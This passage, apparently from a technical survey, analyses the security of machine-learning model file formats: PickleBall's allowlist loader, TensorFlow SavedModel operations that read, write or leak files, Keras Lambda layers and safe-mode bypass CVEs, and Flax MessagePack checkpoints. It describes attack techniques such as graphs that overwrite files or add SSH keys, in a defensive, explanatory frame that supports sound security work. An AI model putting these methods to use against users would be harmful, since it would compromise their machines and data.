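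A replacement for Python's `pickle` module enforces the lists during loading. When it encounters an import that isn't permitted, it inserts an inert placeholder and raises an error only if something later tries to use the placeholder. This lets a model load even if the analysis missed, for example, the type of an old training setting not needed for inference.

The researchers tested PickleBall on 252 benign models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious models. Two earlier scanning projects had found 82 of the malicious models on Hugging Face, and the researchers made the other two to evade scanners. A benign model counted as a success only if it loaded and gave the same output on a test input as when loaded with ordinary pickle. PickleBall succeeded on 201 benign models (79.8%), and PyTorch's restricted loader with its default table succeeded on 157 (62.3%). Both loaders refused all 84 malicious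 models.

| Library | Benign models | Loaded with `weights_only=True` | Loaded with PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| flair | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| YOLOv11 | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| MeloTTS | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 11 others | 149 | 149 | 149 |

The overall percentages depend heavily on which libraries the team chose. PickleBall's whole advantage over PyTorch's loader comes from four libraries, and it offers no gain in compatibility for models from the other eleven. Of its 51 failures, 36 are YOLOv11 models. Many YOLO files refer to the same class by inconsistent names, which the policy doesn't cover. PickleBall did worse than PyTorch's loader with MeloTTS because two models load another pickle during inference.

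The policies are fast enough for practical use. Generating one took a median of 14 seconds, and a library's maintainers would need to do it only when the code changes. Enforcing it added a median of 0.42 milliseconds to loading. Preparation takes more work, because the researchers had to edit about 10 to 100 lines of source code by hand in each of five of the 16 libraries before their analysis tool could handle them.

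The perfect score on malicious files is limited evidence of security, because every one of those files called a function that did not belong in a model, and an allowlist is good at stopping such calls. PyTorch's loader also scored 100%, although CVE-2026-24747 was still undisclosed and unpatched when the paper came out. The test included no files that corrupted memory, and the researchers excluded denial of service from their threat model. They also left open whether an attacker could cause harm by combining only permitted calls. They knew of no such attack on PickleBall, but its policies permit at least 61 callable items for every library they tested.

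## TensorFlow SavedModel and checkpoints

TensorFlow's full-model format, SavedModel, is a directory that holds a complete TensorFlow program and its weights. A TensorFlow checkpoint holds only the weights, and every SavedModel contains one. Neither format uses pickle. Keras now recommends its own `.keras` format, but TensorFlow Serving, the framework's production server, still runs SavedModels. Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Threats* notes that JAX users can also export to SavedModel.

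### What the directory contains

This code saves a model that multiplies its input, as a row, by w:

```python
class Tiny(tf.Module):
    def __init__(self):
        super().__init__()
        self.w = tf.Variable([[1., 2.], [3., 4.]])

    @tf.function(input_signature=[tf.TensorSpec([1, 2], tf.float32)])
    def __call__(self, x):
        return x @ self.w

tf.saved_model.save(Tiny(), "tiny")
```

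| Path in `tiny/` | Contents |
|---|---|
| `saved_model.pb` | The computation graph, here one matrix multiplication, and the names of the functions that users can call |
| `variables/variables.index` | The name, number type and shape of w, and its position in the data file |
| `variables/variables.data-00000-of-00001` | The 16 bytes of w, with a short description of the saved objects |
| `assets/` | Files that the graph uses, such as a vocabulary list (empty here) |
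| `fingerprint.pb` | Hashes that identify the contents |

The fingerprint helps to tell two models apart but, like the checksums in a PyTorch archive, it gives no protection against deliberate changes.

The directory contains no Python code from the `Tiny` class. TensorFlow's *Using the SavedModel format* explains that `tf.function` traces the method into TensorFlow operations, and that saving the model stores only those operations. A Python `print` in `__call__` would run on the publisher's machine during tracing and never on the recipient's.

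TensorFlow has an operation that calls back into Python, `tf.py_function`, but *Machine Learning Models are Code* (2023), a report from the security company HiddenLayer, found that it does not persist when a model is saved, because it works only in the process that created it. Keras can add its own metadata to a SavedModel, including Python code for its Lambda layers, but Keras's loader handles that metadata, not TensorFlow's.

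### From loading to calling a function

An older copy of TensorFlow's loader, kept with the Android source code, does the following when a user loads `tiny` and calls it:

| Step | What happens to `tiny` | Stored operations that can run in other models |
|---|---|---|
| Read the graph | TensorFlow parses `saved_model.pb` and rebuilds the functions | None |
| Rebuild the objects | It creates the module and the variable w, and connects them to the functions | Functions that create resources, such as lookup tables |
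| Restore the checkpoint | It copies the 16 bytes into w | Restore functions that come with some objects |
| Initialize resources | Nothing, because `tiny` has none | Each resource's initialization function |
| Call the model | It multiplies x by w | Everything in the function that the user calls |

The first four steps all take place inside `tf.saved_model.load`, before the user has supplied any input. Stored operations commonly run this early in text models, which often need a lookup table from words to numbers. The table's initialization function fills it from a vocabulary file in `assets/`. Publishers can also write their own such functions, and TensorFlow's documentation has an example of a custom resource with its own creation and initialization steps. TensorFlow 1-style models can also have an initialization operation, which TensorFlow restores as a function.

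The loader does not check which operations an initialization function uses, so an attacker could probably add a file write that runs during loading. The published attacks instead put their operations in the function that the user calls.

This helps explain why security companies disagree about when a malicious SavedModel acts. HiddenLayer triggered its attacks by running the model, and Palo Alto Networks classes such attacks as run-time threats. JFrog's *TensorFlow SavedModel with malicious operators* lists model load as the trigger. But JFrog's own examples put the file operation in `__call__`, so they would do nothing until someone called the model. JFrog's label still implies sound advice, because it isn't safe to inspect a stranger's SavedModel by loading it.

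JFrog's recommended check does not follow that advice. Its script calls `tf.saved_model.load` before listing the file operations it finds, so any initialization functions have already run by then. It also checks only signatures, the functions a publisher has labelled for tools such as TensorFlow Serving, but a custom module can have callable functions without signatures. The published script also crashes at the first suspicious operation because it prints an undefined variable. A safer check would parse `saved_model.pb` as data, the way `pickletools` reads a pickle.

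### How a graph without Python acts on the machine

TensorFlow's standard operations include more than arithmetic. `ReadFile` loads a file into a tensor, `WriteFile` writes a tensor to a file, and `MatchingFiles` lists the files that fit a pattern. Training programs use these to handle data, and a saved graph can contain them like any other operation. One extra line in `Tiny` is enough:

```python
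    def __call__(self, x):
        tf.io.write_file("note.txt", "hello")
        return x @ self.w
```

For the input (1, 1), this model still returns (4, 6), and each call writes `note.txt`. TensorFlow runs the write even though nothing uses its result, because it keeps operations that have side effects.

Writing files can lead to arbitrary code execution if another program later runs what the model wrote. HiddenLayer lists several targets, including the Python files that TensorFlow uses and the pages of a web server. It also built a model that searches the disk for `.aspx` web pages and overwrites each one with a script that an attacker can control remotely. Unlike a malicious pickle, these attacks need a process with write access to the right files, and some also need a second event, such as a restart.

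A model that can read files can leak them through its output, even on a machine with no network access. HiddenLayer's simplest example outputs the contents of `secret.txt`. Many services return only a predicted class, so HiddenLayer also made an image model that leaks a file one byte at a time in response to particular images. An attacker who can query the service can then reconstruct the file from the predictions.

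### Custom operations

Developers can add their own operations to TensorFlow, usually written in C++. A SavedModel that uses one stores the operation's name and settings but not its code. The code is in a compiled library, which the recipient's program must load separately before TensorFlow can run the operation.

Palo Alto Networks' scanner flags every operation outside the standard set because an attacker could use a custom operation to run code. But a SavedModel can't supply that code by itself. A publisher could put a library containing the code in the format's `assets.extra` directory, which is for additional files, but TensorFlow ignores that directory. The attacker would have to persuade the recipient to install the library, with the model as the reason for doing so.

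If a company has already installed a library of custom operations, a malicious SavedModel that it loads can call them with arguments the attacker chose. For most victims, though, the standard operations are the greater danger because every TensorFlow installation has them.

### A systematic search for capable operations

A scanner can look for `ReadFile` and `WriteFile` by name. In *My model is malware to you*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for other parts of TensorFlow 2.15.0 that could read and write files less visibly. They first identified the APIs (the functions TensorFlow offers to programmers) that persist in a saved model, since an attacker can't use the rest. They then used large language models to classify what each of these APIs can do.

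The search found 1,083 persistent APIs, which the researchers sorted into five main capabilities, file access and network messaging among them. That number counts everything that survives saving and is not a count of dangerous functions. The team used 20 of the APIs to make five building blocks for attacks, and combined those into four complete attacks. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026), which tested a monitoring tool on the published attack code, describes what each one does:

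- The code-execution attack creates a Python file that takes the place of a widely used library. Python code that imports the library then runs the attacker's file.
- The file-leak attack reads a sensitive file, such as an SSH private key (a credential for logging in to other machines), and sends it to the attacker's server.
- The IP-exposure attack sends a request to the attacker's server, which reveals the victim's network address.
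- The shell-access attack adds the attacker's key to the list of keys that may log in to the victim's account. It sends the username to the attacker, who can then log in over SSH.

All four attacks take effect when the victim runs the model. The shell-access attack also requires the victim's machine to accept SSH connections from outside, and many workstations do not accept them.

Hugging Face, TensorFlow Hub and the open-source scanner ModelScan detected none of the four attacks. TensorFlow Hub's result is weak evidence about scanning, because Digregorio and colleagues found no public mention of automated scanning there. The other two results are more informative, since Hugging Face and ModelScan do check models for malicious content. Zhu and colleagues reported the attacks to Google, Hugging Face and ModelScan.

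Nabeel and Starov (2025), in *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs*, made a similar search of TensorFlow 2.18.0 for Palo Alto Networks. They had a language model read the source code and then verified its findings by hand. Their examples show why a search by name misses these operations:

| Operation | Ordinary use | Use in an attack |
|---|---|---|
| `FixedLengthRecordDatasetV2` | Reads training data in records of equal length | Reads any file, one byte at a time if the record length is 1 |
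| `InitializeTableFromTextFile` | Fills a lookup table | Reads a file of keys and values |
| `PrintV2` | Prints a message | Appends text to a file |
| `SaveSlices` | Saves tensors | Writes a file |
| `DebugIdentity` | Copies a tensor to a debugger | Sends data to another machine |
| `rpc_client` and `rpc_call` | Call functions on another machine | Receive and send data |

The sample attacks in their paper are less convincing than the list. Both pass data through `tf.py_function`, so if HiddenLayer is right about that operation, they would fail on a victim's machine. The attacks by Zhu and colleagues have better support because the team published working code and others have run it. Ali and Case (2026) also reran all four in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, and their monitor of running models' behavior detected each one.

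Zhu and colleagues proposed detecting such models without running them, by parsing the graph, finding the operations that an attacker could exploit, and inspecting their parameters for suspicious file paths and network addresses. Checking only the operations' names would raise false alarms. JFrog notes that many legitimate models use `ReadFile` to load input from a path that the user supplies. Inspecting the parameters may still be inconclusive, since a graph can assemble a path from pieces while it runs, as HiddenLayer's disk search did.

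### Snyk's "No" and TensorFlow's warning

A table in the Snyk article by Thoemmes has the entry "No" for SavedModel in the column "Can Contain Deserialization Code Execution Exploit(s)". In their security policy, TensorFlow's developers tell users who load an untrusted SavedModel to assume that the process "effectively executes arbitrary code".

Thoemmes's column covers only code that runs during deserialization, as code in a pickle does. Its "No" for SavedModel is mostly right, because the loader parses a description of a graph and the file has no instruction that imports `exec` or `os.system`. The table omits one exception, which is that initialization functions run during loading.

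TensorFlow's developers address the broader question of what a process might do once it accepts an untrusted graph. They base their warning on how powerful the available operations are, and the four attacks by Zhu and colleagues support it. Someone deciding whether to use a downloaded model needs to know this. A user who relied on the "No" would be protected from a malicious pickle but still exposed to a model that overwrites files when first called.

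The table is also unreliable because it doesn't match Thoemmes's own text. He groups the ONNX format with TensorFlow's as safer than pickle, because neither stores weights in a way that an attacker can exploit to run code, but the table gives ONNX a "Yes" and SavedModel a "No". He also warns that the implementation of a custom layer could include Python code in either case, which the table doesn't show.

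### Why a checkpoint is safer

A checkpoint for `Tiny` contains w but not the multiplication, so the recipient restores it into a model built from their own code:

```python
model = Tiny()
tf.train.Checkpoint(model=model).restore(path).assert_consumed()
```

A hostile checkpoint can therefore change the numbers in `w` and make the model give wrong answers, but it can't add a `WriteFile` operation, because the recipient's code determines which operations run.

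The remaining risk comes from what that code does with the restored values. TensorFlow variables can hold text as well as numbers, and the security policy gives the case of a program that builds a file path from a stored string. Suppose the recipient's version of `Tiny` also keeps the location of its log file in a variable:

```python
self.log_path = tf.Variable("logs/run.txt")
...
tf.io.write_file(self.log_path, message)
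```

The checkpoint now supplies the value of `log_path`. An attacker could set it to the path of the user's SSH keys or a startup script, and the next log message would overwrite that file. The program contains no malicious code and the checkpoint contains only data. TensorFlow's developers warn that this kind of substitution could allow arbitrary reads, writes or code execution. The severity depends on the program. Here the attacker chooses the file but not necessarily the message. This attack wouldn't work on a model like the original `Tiny`, whose only variable is a matrix of floats.

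A SavedModel's assets have a similar weakness. An independent report on Hugging Face, *TensorFlow SavedModel Asset Path Resolution (Policy-Sensitive Hardening Report)* (2026), tested version 2.21.0 and found that the loader joins an asset's filename to the model's directory without checking the result. A filename with enough `../` parts, or an absolute path, points to a file elsewhere on the disk. In the test, a program that read the model's asset got the contents of a Windows system file instead. This gives an attacker little extra power if the program also runs the model's graph, since the graph could use `ReadFile` on the same path. It matters more for a program that loads a SavedModel only to use its assets. The report also tested a model with extremely large tensor dimensions, meant to exhaust memory, and TensorFlow rejected it.

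### Why TensorFlow does not treat these attacks as vulnerabilities

TensorFlow's developers recognize a vulnerability only when it affects a use that their policy describes as safe. They exclude untrusted checkpoints. They also exclude running untrusted models, which they regard as equivalent to running untrusted code. By this reasoning, a SavedModel that overwrites a file does not exploit a vulnerability, because it is a program doing what its author wrote. The developers advise users to run untrusted models in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the machine.

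Google applied the same reasoning to HiddenLayer's report in 2023, replying that the issue was not severe enough to track as a security bug and suggesting using a sandbox. The policy already included the sentence "TensorFlow itself is not a sandbox", and TensorFlow's developers listed reading files, using the network and starting other processes among the things a graph may do.

The exclusion covers bugs as well as features that work as designed. Memory corruption in an operation counts as a vulnerability only if an attacker can trigger it through a benign, production-grade model. GitLab's *CVE-2020-26268* (2020) records a flaw that might not qualify today: the operation `ImmutableConst`, which maps a file on disk into a tensor, crashed Python if the requested data type was text instead of whole numbers. The developers also exclude denial of service by a model. A company that runs several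 customers' models on one server is responsible for isolating them from each other.

TensorFlow's position on untrusted models is consistent, and a narrower one would be hard to defend, because TensorFlow can't block file access in graphs without breaking legitimate models that use it. PyTorch's developers take the same view of untrusted models, but they also offer `weights_only=True` and patch bypasses of it. `tf.saved_model.load` has no such restricted mode, so it has no equivalent protection for attackers to bypass or developers to patch.

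A lack of CVEs is therefore not evidence that SavedModels are safe. Upgrading TensorFlow fixes bugs in its code but does not remove the file and network operations, and a dependency checker will not report them. TensorFlow's developers do not expect scanning to solve this either, and their policy states that there are currently "no good ways to detect malicious models".

### TFLite

TFLite is TensorFlow's format for phones and other small devices. A `.tflite` file holds both the graph and the weights in a compact binary layout called FlatBuffers. A program opens the file with an interpreter and calls `invoke` to run the model. Thoemmes's table also has a "No" for TFLite, with the same limited meaning as the "No" for SavedModel.

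TFLite has a smaller set of built-in operations, mostly calculations on tensors, so a graph has fewer ways to reach files or the network. As with SavedModel, a custom operation needs code that the app's developer has already included. The interpreter still parses a complex binary format, so a malicious file could corrupt memory. TensorFlow's security policy covers the whole TensorFlow ecosystem, including TFLite. A `.tflite` file from an unknown source is therefore a smaller risk than a SavedModel, but its safety depends on the interpreter and on the operations that the app has added.

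## Keras model files and safe mode

Keras can save a model in three kinds of file. This code writes one of each for a model that multiplies its input, as a row, by w:

```python
model = keras.Sequential([
    keras.Input((2,)),
    keras.layers.Dense(2, use_bias=False, name="w"),
])
model.set_weights([np.array([[1., 2.], [3., 4.]])])

model.save("tiny.keras")                # current full-model format
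model.save("tiny.h5")                   # older full-model format
model.save_weights("tiny.weights.h5")   # weights only
```

| File | Where the structure is | Where the 16 bytes of w are | How a recipient loads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `tiny.keras` (a ZIP archive) | `config.json` | `model.weights.h5`, inside the archive | `load_model` |
| `tiny.h5` | JSON text attached to the file | The same file | `load_model` |
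| `tiny.weights.h5` | Nowhere | The same file | `load_weights`, on a model that already exists |

HDF5, which uses the `.h5` extension, is a general format for scientific data that stores arrays in folders within a single file. Keras added the `.keras` archive in version 2.11, and the package's PyPI page, *Keras 3*, describes it as the up-to-date format. Keras 3 still opens older full-model HDF5 files, with a warning that the format is legacy.

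With either full-model format, Keras builds the layers from the JSON.

### From JSON entries to Python objects

In shortened form, `config.json` describes the only layer of `tiny.keras` like this:

```json
{
  "module": "keras.layers",
  "class_name": "Dense",
  "config": {"name": "w", "units": 2, "use_bias": false},
  "build_config": {"input_shape": [null, 2]}
}
```

JFrog traces the start of the loading process to a function that checks whether the source is a file, a directory or a Hugging Face repository. For a `.keras` file, Keras then does the following:

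1. It parses `config.json` into Python dictionaries.
2. For each entry, it imports the module and looks up the class. Here it finds `Dense`.
3. It passes the `config` values to the class's `from_config` method, which normally hands them to the constructor. Some values are themselves entries, and Keras rebuilds those in the same way.
4. It calls the layers on placeholder inputs to reconnect them and work out their shapes.
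5. It copies the arrays from `model.weights.h5` into the finished layers.

JSON has no instruction for running code, but steps 2 to 4 let a file do much of what a pickle can. The `module` and `class_name` fields serve the same purpose as pickle's `GLOBAL`, and the `config` values resemble the arguments to `REDUCE`. Digregorio and colleagues conclude that the security of such a format depends on the checks made as the JSON is turned into Python objects.

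As with a whole PyTorch module, the code for each layer class comes from the recipient's machine and not from the file.

### Lambda layers store compiled Python

`Lambda` layers are an exception. A user can turn a short Python function into a layer, as in `keras.layers.Lambda(lambda x: x * 2)`. Keras saves the function itself as Python bytecode, the compiled instructions that the Python interpreter runs.

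The security company Corgea quotes the Keras 3.14.1 code that loads a `Lambda` layer's function. The function's JSON entry has the class name `__lambda__` and a text field containing the bytecode. The loader decodes the text, reads it with Python's `marshal` module and turns the result into a function. Keras then calls that function in step 4, so a malicious `Lambda` layer can run code at load time as well as on every later input.

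Digregorio and colleagues list pickle as the code format in these files, but `marshal` is a separate format that Python uses for compiled code (bytecode). Bytecode changes between Python versions. The source code of Keras (2024) includes a warning to load these layers only in the environment where they were saved, and a recommendation to write a layer class instead.

The metadata that Keras adds to a SavedModel can contain the same bytecode. Keras 2 writes a JSON description of each layer to a file called `keras_metadata.pb`, and its `load_model` rebuilds the `Lambda` function from that file. Keras 3's `load_model` no longer opens SavedModels.

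CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, treated the unrestricted `Lambda` layers of Keras 2 as a code-injection vulnerability. It compared them with pickle because both bundle code with data.

### What safe mode blocks

Keras 2.13 added a `safe_mode` argument to `load_model` and turned it on by default. In safe mode, the loader raises an error when it reaches an entry marked `__lambda__`, before decoding the bytecode. A user can turn safe mode off for one call with `safe_mode=False`, or for the whole process with `keras.config.enable_unsafe_deserialization()`.

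Safe mode is much narrower than its name suggests. As first written, it refused embedded bytecode but did not cover the other ways a JSON entry could lead to a function call. For example, a `Lambda` layer can refer to an existing function by module and name, which leaves no bytecode to refuse. Safe mode also did not cover the reading of weights.

### The four flaws of 2025

Safe mode and the `.keras` format had no CVEs until 2025. This was weak evidence that they were secure, because Keras's developers had fixed at least one problem without an advisory. In January 2025, they stopped Keras from unpickling data in `.npz` files, a little-used alternative for storing weights. Someone had reported the problem through a bug-bounty site in February 2024, but the site had apparently rejected the report.

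In CVE-2025-1550, the Keras loader imported any module that an entry in the model file named. If the name led to an ordinary Python function instead of a class, the loader used the function as a layer without further checks. The file could supply the function's arguments through the fields that describe how layers connect. NVD's *CVE-2025-1550 Detail* confirms that this worked with safe mode on. Keras 3.9 added a check, quoted by JFrog, that the first part of the module's name is `keras`, `keras_hub`, `keras_cv` or `keras_nlp`.

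**Keras's own functions (CVE-2025-8747 and CVE-2025-9906).** The new check tested where a function came from but not what it did, and Keras contains functions that no model file should be able to call. JFrog found that a model file could call `keras.utils.get_file` to download a file to any location the attacker chose (CVE-2025-8747). Overwriting certain files this way can lead to code execution.

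Digregorio and colleagues independently found the same weakness and used it to turn off safe mode from inside the file. Keras processed the entry that changed the setting before it reached a malicious `Lambda` layer, so the user's `safe_mode=True` no longer applied. This vulnerability is CVE-2025-9906.

Keras 3.11.0 fixed both. Anything a file imports must now belong to `KerasSaveable`, the family of classes Keras is designed to save, such as layers and models. The developers also blocked several internal functions by name.

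Before version 3.11.3, Keras ignored the safe mode setting when loading full-model files in the older `.h5` format, so an attacker needed only an ordinary `Lambda` layer to run code (CVE-2025-9905). The fix also applied the newer import restrictions to these files. TensorFlow's reference page for `load_model` still describes `safe_mode` as applying only to the `.keras` format.

### Flaws disclosed since September 2025

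Once files could import only Keras's own saveable classes, researchers looked for classes that were dangerous in themselves. They found several whose settings can point to other files or contain other formats. All of the following worked with `safe_mode=True`:

| Disclosed | Part of Keras | What a hostile file could do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | `TorchModuleWrapper`, a layer that contains a PyTorch module | Run code at load time |
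| October 2025 | `StringLookup`, a layer that converts words to numbers | Read a local file or make a network request at load time |
| February 2026 | The reader for HDF5 weights | Copy a local file's bytes into the weights |
| April 2026 | `TFSMLayer`, a layer that runs a SavedModel | Run an attacker's TensorFlow graph at inference |

`TorchModuleWrapper` brought PyTorch's pickle problem into Keras. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Keras package* lists versions 3.11.0 to 3.11.2 as affected. According to HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2025), Keras published a fix on 13 August 2025, two weeks after receiving the report, and HiddenLayer disclosed the flaw on 17 October. The advisory's example loaded a model from Hugging Face with JAX as the backend, so the victim did not have to be running Keras on PyTorch.

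The settings for `StringLookup` can specify where to find its vocabulary. GitLab's *CVE-2025-12058* (2025) explains that this location can be any local path or a remote address. The request to a remote address comes from the victim's machine, so it may reach internal services that an outsider could not.

OSV's *CVE-2026-1462* (2026) describes the `TFSMLayer` flaw, in which a `.keras` file could make Keras load a SavedModel from a path in the JSON. Keras now refuses this layer in safe mode, according to the release notes in *pypi Keras 3.13.2*. OSV lists only 3.13.0 as affected, but the date of the fix suggests 3.13.1 has the flaw too.

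The HDF5 flaw, CVE-2026-1669, also affects weights-only files. An HDF5 file can refer to another file for an array's bytes. A hostile `tiny.weights.h5` could declare w as a 2×2 matrix of floats and point to the first 16 bytes of a private file, which Keras would then load as the weights. Given the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the model would return the two rows of w, from which an attacker could usually recover the bytes. The attacker needs to see those outputs or get a copy of the model after the victim saves it again. According to VersionEye's *Python/keras/3.13.1*, safe mode covers rebuilding objects, not loading weights.

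Keras's first fix did not cover virtual datasets, another HDF5 feature that reads data from other files. According to the release notes in *pypi keras 3.14.1*, Keras now bans both external links and virtual datasets, and also checks files in the older `.h5` format.

HDF5 files can also exhaust memory. GitLab's example is a file of 100 to 400 kilobytes that declares an array of 50 million by 50 million numbers, which would need 10 petabytes as 32-bit floats. Keras 3.13.2 fixed this in `KerasFileEditor`, a tool for inspecting and editing model files. `load_model` had a similar flaw until 3.15.0.

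In July 2026, a mistake was found in the original `Lambda` check. According to *CVE-2026-12481* (2026), a record from INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, the check treated an unset `safe_mode` as if the user had switched it off. `load_model` sets the value itself, so the flaw affects programs that call lower-level functions such as `keras.layers.deserialize` directly. Corgea found the faulty line in Keras 3.14.0 and 3.14.1. In 3.15.0, safe mode stays on unless `safe_mode` is explicitly `False`.

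INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12484* (2026) records a similar problem with unset values in `TorchModuleWrapper`. Its description lists 3.15.0 as vulnerable, but OSV's *GHSA-v2w2-w228-c444* (2026) repeats that description alongside a version list in which 3.15.0 contains the fix. The version list is more plausible because the fix for `Lambda` also arrived in 3.15.0, but the records alone don't confirm this.

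PyPI lists 3.15.1 as the current Keras release, and safe mode remains on by default, but many installations are older. According to pepy.tech's *keras* page, version 3.10.0 accounted for 26.0% of downloads during one quarter of 2026, and 3.15.1 for 22.9%. Version 3.10.0 is vulnerable to three of the four flaws from 2025. Another 8.2% of downloads were of versions 2.10.0 and 2.11.0, which have no safe mode. These figures include automated builds, so they don't measure how many people use each version.

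### Whether safe mode is a security boundary

Google's security staff and Keras's developers have differed on whether to treat safe mode as a security boundary. A security boundary is a protection that its maintainers promise to defend, so any way around it counts as a vulnerability.

Digregorio and colleagues first reported the ignored `.h5` setting to Google's open-source security team, which handles reports for Google-affiliated projects. The team marked it "Won't Fix (Infeasible)" and replied that it would no longer treat safe mode as a security boundary. It had changed its view after the attack that reused Keras's own functions. In a private exchange about one of the reports, Google's staff wrote that a truly safe mode "isn't really possible" in Python because "models are code". They said they did not speak for the Keras team and suggested raising the issue on GitHub.

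Keras's developers accepted the same report and fixed the flaw by extending safe mode's protection to `.h5` files. They could instead have made `load_model` refuse `safe_mode=True` for these files, which would at least have stopped users from wrongly believing they were protected. Google then assigned the flaw a CVE, although its staff did not consider safe mode a security boundary.

Later events support Google's assessment. PyTorch's restricted loader permits only a short list of functions, but Keras has to accept every layer that users should be able to share, and it takes each layer's settings from the file. Any layer that opens a file or loads another format can create a new bypass, as `TorchModuleWrapper`, `StringLookup` and `TFSMLayer` did.

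In current versions of Keras with default settings, an attack using an ordinary `Lambda` layer no longer works in either full-model format. Because Keras publishes bypasses as vulnerabilities, a dependency checker can warn users about old versions. Safe mode is worth keeping on, but it isn't enough protection for opening a stranger's model on a machine that holds credentials or private data.

### How practitioners judge the settings

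Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed people who work with models. They recruited participants through social media and direct contact, without disclosing that the study was about security. Sixty-two people completed the survey, but the results cover only the 53 who had experience loading or sharing models. Of these, 33 had machine learning or AI as their main field, nine specialized in cybersecurity, and 11 came from related fields.

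The participants rated how comfortable they would feel running four short loading scripts, on a scale from 1 to 10, and gave reasons for any discomfort:

| Script | Average comfort | Participants worried about arbitrary code execution |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, `safe_mode=False` | 4.5 | 44 (83.0%) |
| Keras, `safe_mode=True` | 7.8 | 8 (15.1%) |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=False` | 5.9 | 28 (52.8%) |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=True` | 7.0 | 13 (24.5%) |

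Four of the eight participants who still worried about code execution with safe mode on were cybersecurity specialists. Of the other 44 participants, 40 did not consider it a concern.

Far fewer participants worried about `weights_only=False` than about `safe_mode=False`, even though `weights_only=False` lets a pickle call any function. The names may explain this, because switching off something called "safe" sounds dangerous, while `weights_only` sounds like a choice about what to load. But the researchers also told participants that `weights_only=True` required them to get the model's code separately, perhaps from someone else. That could explain why the PyTorch setting reassured people less, and the survey can't separate the two effects.

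The rise in comfort was statistically significant for both settings (p = 3 × 10⁻⁹ for Keras and 0.005 for PyTorch). However, the sample was small and not random, and the researchers call their findings indicative rather than representative. The two Keras scripts differed only in the value of `safe_mode`, which may have drawn more attention to it than it would get in ordinary work. Participants also rated their comfort without having to decide whether to load a real file. The survey is reasonable evidence that these settings reassure people who notice them, but it can't show how many practitioners rely on safe mode when they load a stranger's model.

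## Flax and JAX checkpoints

Flax's own weight files use MessagePack, a general-purpose binary encoding that resembles a compact JSON. The loader turns them into nested dictionaries of arrays and has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so Hugging Face's advice is right that these files avoid pickle's dangers. But JAX users also share Orbax directories, exported functions and pickles, and that advice does not cover all of those.

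This code defines a model that multiplies its input, as a row, by w, and then encodes the weights:

```python
class Tiny(nn.Module):
    @nn.compact
    def __call__(self, x):
        w = self.param("w", nn.initializers.zeros_init(), (2, 2))
        return x @ w

params = {"w": jnp.array([[1., 2.], [3., 4.]])}
data = flax.serialization.to_bytes(params)
```

Only the matrix and its name go into `data`. A recipient needs their own copy of `Tiny` to use them, and `Tiny().apply({"params": params}, x)` then returns (4, 6) for the input (1, 1). As with any weight file, the recipient also has to trust the model code, in this case `Tiny`.

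### The 36 bytes of w

MessagePack has built-in codes for numbers, text, lists, dictionaries and raw bytes. It also lets an application define extension types, each with a number and some content. Flax uses extension type 1 for arrays, and its content is itself a small MessagePack list. For w, the whole file is 36 bytes long:

| Bytes | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `81` | A dictionary with one entry |
| `A1 77` | One character of text, "w" |
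| `C7 1E 01` | 30 bytes of content, extension type 1 |
| `93` | A list of three items |
| `92 02 02` | The shape, (2, 2) |
| `A7 66 6C 6F 61 74 33 32` | Seven characters of text, "float32" |
| `C4 10` | 16 raw bytes follow |
| `00 00 80 3F 00 00 00 40 00 00 40 40 00 00 80 40` | The numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 |

The format has no version number or checksum. The type name also leaves out the byte order, so Flax assumes that the reader's machine uses the same order as the writer's.

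MessagePack can't store a single item of 2 GiB or more, so Flax splits any array over 1 GiB into pieces and saves them in a dictionary with the key `__msgpack_chunked_array__`. The loader rejoins the pieces when it finds that key.

### What the decoder can build

The `msgpack` package parses the file and passes each extension item to a short function in Flax. That function compares the item's code with three known values:

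| Extension code | What Flax returns |
|---|---|
| 1 | An array |
| 2 | A complex number |
| 3 | A single NumPy number |
| Any other code | An `ExtType` object that holds the code and the undecoded bytes |

If an attacker invents an extension type, such as 9, the recipient's program receives only that number and some bytes, and nothing interprets them. The `msgpack` package reads one reserved code, −1, as a timestamp before it reaches Flax.

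To rebuild w, Flax unpacks the 30 bytes into a shape, a type name and a buffer. It uses NumPy to look up the type named "float32", interpret the buffer as an array of that type, and reshape the array to 2×2.

Neither of the two strings that the file supplies during loading can select a function. "w" becomes a dictionary key, and "float32" goes to `np.dtype`, which recognises descriptions of data types and raises an error for `exec`. The format has no counterpart to pickle's `GLOBAL` or the `module` field in a Keras file.

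The one type name that needs care is NumPy's "object" type. Object arrays hold the memory addresses of Python objects, and a file that could supply those addresses might corrupt memory. Flax refuses to save object arrays but does not repeat the check when it loads a file. NumPy's `frombuffer` function prevents the problem because it won't create an object array from raw bytes.

### `from_bytes` and its template

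A user can call `msgpack_restore` to get whatever dictionary the file contains. The usual function, `from_bytes`, also takes a template, which is an object with the structure the user expects:

```python
template = {"w": jnp.zeros((2, 2))}
restored = flax.serialization.from_bytes(template, data)
```

Flax decodes the whole file and then walks through the template. For each value in the template, it uses the value's Python type to look up a restore function in a registry. The running program fills this registry and the type comes from the template, so the file does not determine which function runs.

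A JAX `Partial` is a function with some of its arguments already filled in. Flax saves only the arguments and takes the function from the template, so an attacker cannot substitute another function by editing the checkpoint. Similarly, an older encoding of Python's named tuples includes a `name` field, but Flax ignores it and uses the template's class.

An attacker can still choose the arguments. If a template contained a `Partial` whose function wrote to a file, a checkpoint could supply the path. Most weight files contain no such `Partial`, though a template for a complete training state might.

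The template is much less strict about values. Flax's documentation explains that it allows "assertions that shapes and dtypes don't change", but for arrays the code makes no such assertions. An array type isn't in the registry, and for any unregistered type Flax returns the file's value as it is. With the template above, changes to the file have these effects:

| Change to the file | Result |
|---|---|
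| Rename "w" to "v" | Error, because the template's key is missing |
| Add a second entry, "v" | Loads, and Flax drops "v" |
| Make w a 3×3 matrix | Loads with a 3×3 matrix |
| Store w as 64-bit floats | Loads with 64-bit floats |
| Replace w with the text "hello" | Loads, and `restored["w"]` is the text |
| Give w the extension code 9 | Loads, and `restored["w"]` is an `ExtType` object |
| Name the number type "exec" | Error from NumPy |

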